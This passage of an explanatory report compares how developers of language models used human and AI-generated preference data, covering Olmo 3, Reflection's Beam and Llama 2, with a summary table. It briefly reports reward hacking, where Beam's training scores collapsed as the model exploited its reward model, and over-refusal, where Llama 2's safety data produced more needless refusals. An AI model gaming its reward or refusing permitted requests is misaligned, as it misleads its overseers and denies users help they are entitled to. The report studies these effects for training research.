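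Almost any capable model could supply the judgments, but new prompts were harder to replace. Adding pairs with new prompts improved DPO results. When the developers instead expanded the data to 383,000 pairs using the same 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts, the average score barely changed and some scores fell slightly. Prompts the model had not seen in SFT also worked slightly better than reused ones. These results suggest that people may now contribute more by writing varied prompts than by judging large numbers of answers. But the results come from general benchmarks and may not hold for tasks where an AI judge lacks the necessary expertise.

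The Allen Institute for AI built the preference data for Olmo 3's reasoning model, released in late 2025, without having a judge compare the answers in each pair. A large Qwen3 model wrote the preferred answer and a very small one wrote the rejected answer, on the assumption that the large model's answer would usually be better. In the developers' ablation, further SFT on the large model's answers made Olmo worse, while DPO on the pairs made it better. Apparently, the model could still learn from the contrast between good and bad answers after it had learned what it could from imitating good ones. The ablation doesn't compare these automatic pairs with human preferences on the same prompts.

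This method also can't favor the smaller model's answer. If the larger model is wordier or more flattering, every pair will train the student to be the same, because no annotator is there to choose the other answer.

### Reflection's use of people to calibrate the reward

The American company Reflection returned to human judgments for Beam, its first open-weight model, but used them to check and adjust AI judges rather than to label most of the training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two specialist models, one for coding and other tasks that require tools, and one for values such as accuracy and helpfulness. Reflection used human judgments of conversation quality in developing the second specialist, then combined the two models with on-policy distillation.

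Every two weeks, annotators judged how the latest versions of the model and comparable outside models answered 200 to 300 prompts. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, including correctness, coverage, focus and tone, and compared it with a reference answer. Five annotators judged each pair, and Reflection averaged the judgments of the three who agreed most, much as NVIDIA did for its HelpSteer datasets. If each round used 300 prompts and each prompt produced one pair, a year would yield 39,000 individual judgments, less than 3% of the number of comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2.

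Reflection used the labels to adjust an AI judge for comparing finished versions of the model and a reward model that compared the assistant's answers with reference answers during reinforcement learning. The company needed fresh labels because annotators' priorities changed. In early rounds, their overall preference depended most on how fully an answer covered the request. As the model improved, coverage mattered less and focus mattered more.

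This could affect training. Suppose answer A is one point better than answer B on coverage and one point worse on focus. If early annotators give coverage a weight of 0.6 and focus 0.2, a judge fitted to their labels will score A 0.4 points higher. If later annotators' weights are 0.3 and 0.5, they will prefer B by 0.2 points. A judge that still used the early weights would keep rewarding longer answers after people had begun to find them unfocused.

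The weights could have changed without any change in annotators' tastes, because a quality can only influence a choice if the answers differ in it. Weak early models probably left out parts of many requests, so coverage often separated a good answer from a bad one. Once nearly all answers were complete, annotators had to choose on other grounds.

The calibrated judge predicted that Beam would win 56.5% of comparisons with another open model, GLM-5.2, and human raters preferred Beam 56.3% of the time. The close match is good evidence that the judge was accurate for that comparison, but it covers only one pair of models, and a judge can get the overall win rate right while misjudging many individual answers.

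Reflection's evidence about training is a comparison of three successive versions of its method. In the first, the judge's scores peaked early and then collapsed as the model learned to exploit the reward model. In the second, which used stronger judges and reference answers, scores leveled off early. In the third, after the developers fixed the exploits they found, scores improved throughout training. Too many things changed between versions to isolate the effect of the human labels. Reflection calls these labels its main defense against a model that improves its reward without giving people better answers, but its account of this training includes no version trained with an uncalibrated judge or with old labels.

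Reflection reports using human labels to help correct a side effect of training. To teach the model to ask for missing information, it had trained the model on tasks in which a simulated user withheld some. The model then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The developers added two automatic graders, one to penalize padding such as needless follow-up questions and one to penalize withholding an answer. They set the size of each penalty based on how often the grader's judgments matched human labels. The unwanted questions became less common, though the company gives no figure and didn't test penalties set without human labels.

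Beam's report also shows that an ablation that ends after SFT can miss a benefit that appears later in training. The developers rewrote the reasoning in their SFT data for conversations to make it shorter and less formulaic. The model's score after SFT did not change, but under an identical reinforcement-learning recipe, the model trained on the rewritten data improved much faster than the one trained on the original data. Lambert and colleagues measured WildChat's contribution to Tülu 3 immediately after SFT, so its effect on the finished model could be larger or smaller than 1.2 points.

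### The reports compared

The table lists the main results by date, with the kind of evidence for each.

| Report | Human data used | Comparison made | Result | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* | 27,540 demonstrations written through vendors | Developer's statement: these replaced millions of outside examples | "Notably improved", with no scores | Size, source, quality and style all changed |
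| *Llama 2* | 1.4 million comparisons | Before and after: reward models trained as weekly batches accumulated | Accuracy was still rising at the end | Later batches also contained newer models' answers |
| *Llama 2* | About 100,000 safety examples | Controlled ablation: 0% to 100% of the safety data | Safer answers, equal average helpfulness, more needless refusals | Meta's own reward models gave the safety and helpfulness scores |
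| Llama 3 | Preferences, used partly to select model-written answers | Developer's statement | A capable assistant | No version with more human-written answers |
| *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* | A small part of the data, including HelpSteer2 | Developer's statement | A capable assistant | No version with more human data |
| Ivison and colleagues | Six of 14 preference datasets | Controlled ablation of whole datasets | 51.5 to 58.1 with human judgments, up to 61.0 with GPT-4's | Prompts, answers and size also differ |
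| Ivison and colleagues | Human labels in two of five datasets | Controlled ablation: PPO in place of DPO | PPO better by 0.7 points on average | One starting model |
| Lambert and colleagues | WildChat users' prompts | Controlled ablation: WildChat removed from SFT | Average fell from 60.1 to 58.9 | GPT-4's answers removed as well |
| Lambert and colleagues | No human preference labels | Controlled ablation: five AI judges | Averages from 56.6 to 57.3 | No human judge for comparison |
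| Olmo 3 | None in the reasoning model's preference pairs | Controlled ablation: DPO on pairs or SFT on the preferred answers | DPO helped and SFT hurt | No human preferences for comparison |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Five judgments per pair, on 200 to 300 prompts every two weeks | Before and after: three versions of the training method | The last version improved throughout training | Judges, reference answers and fixes for exploits all changed |
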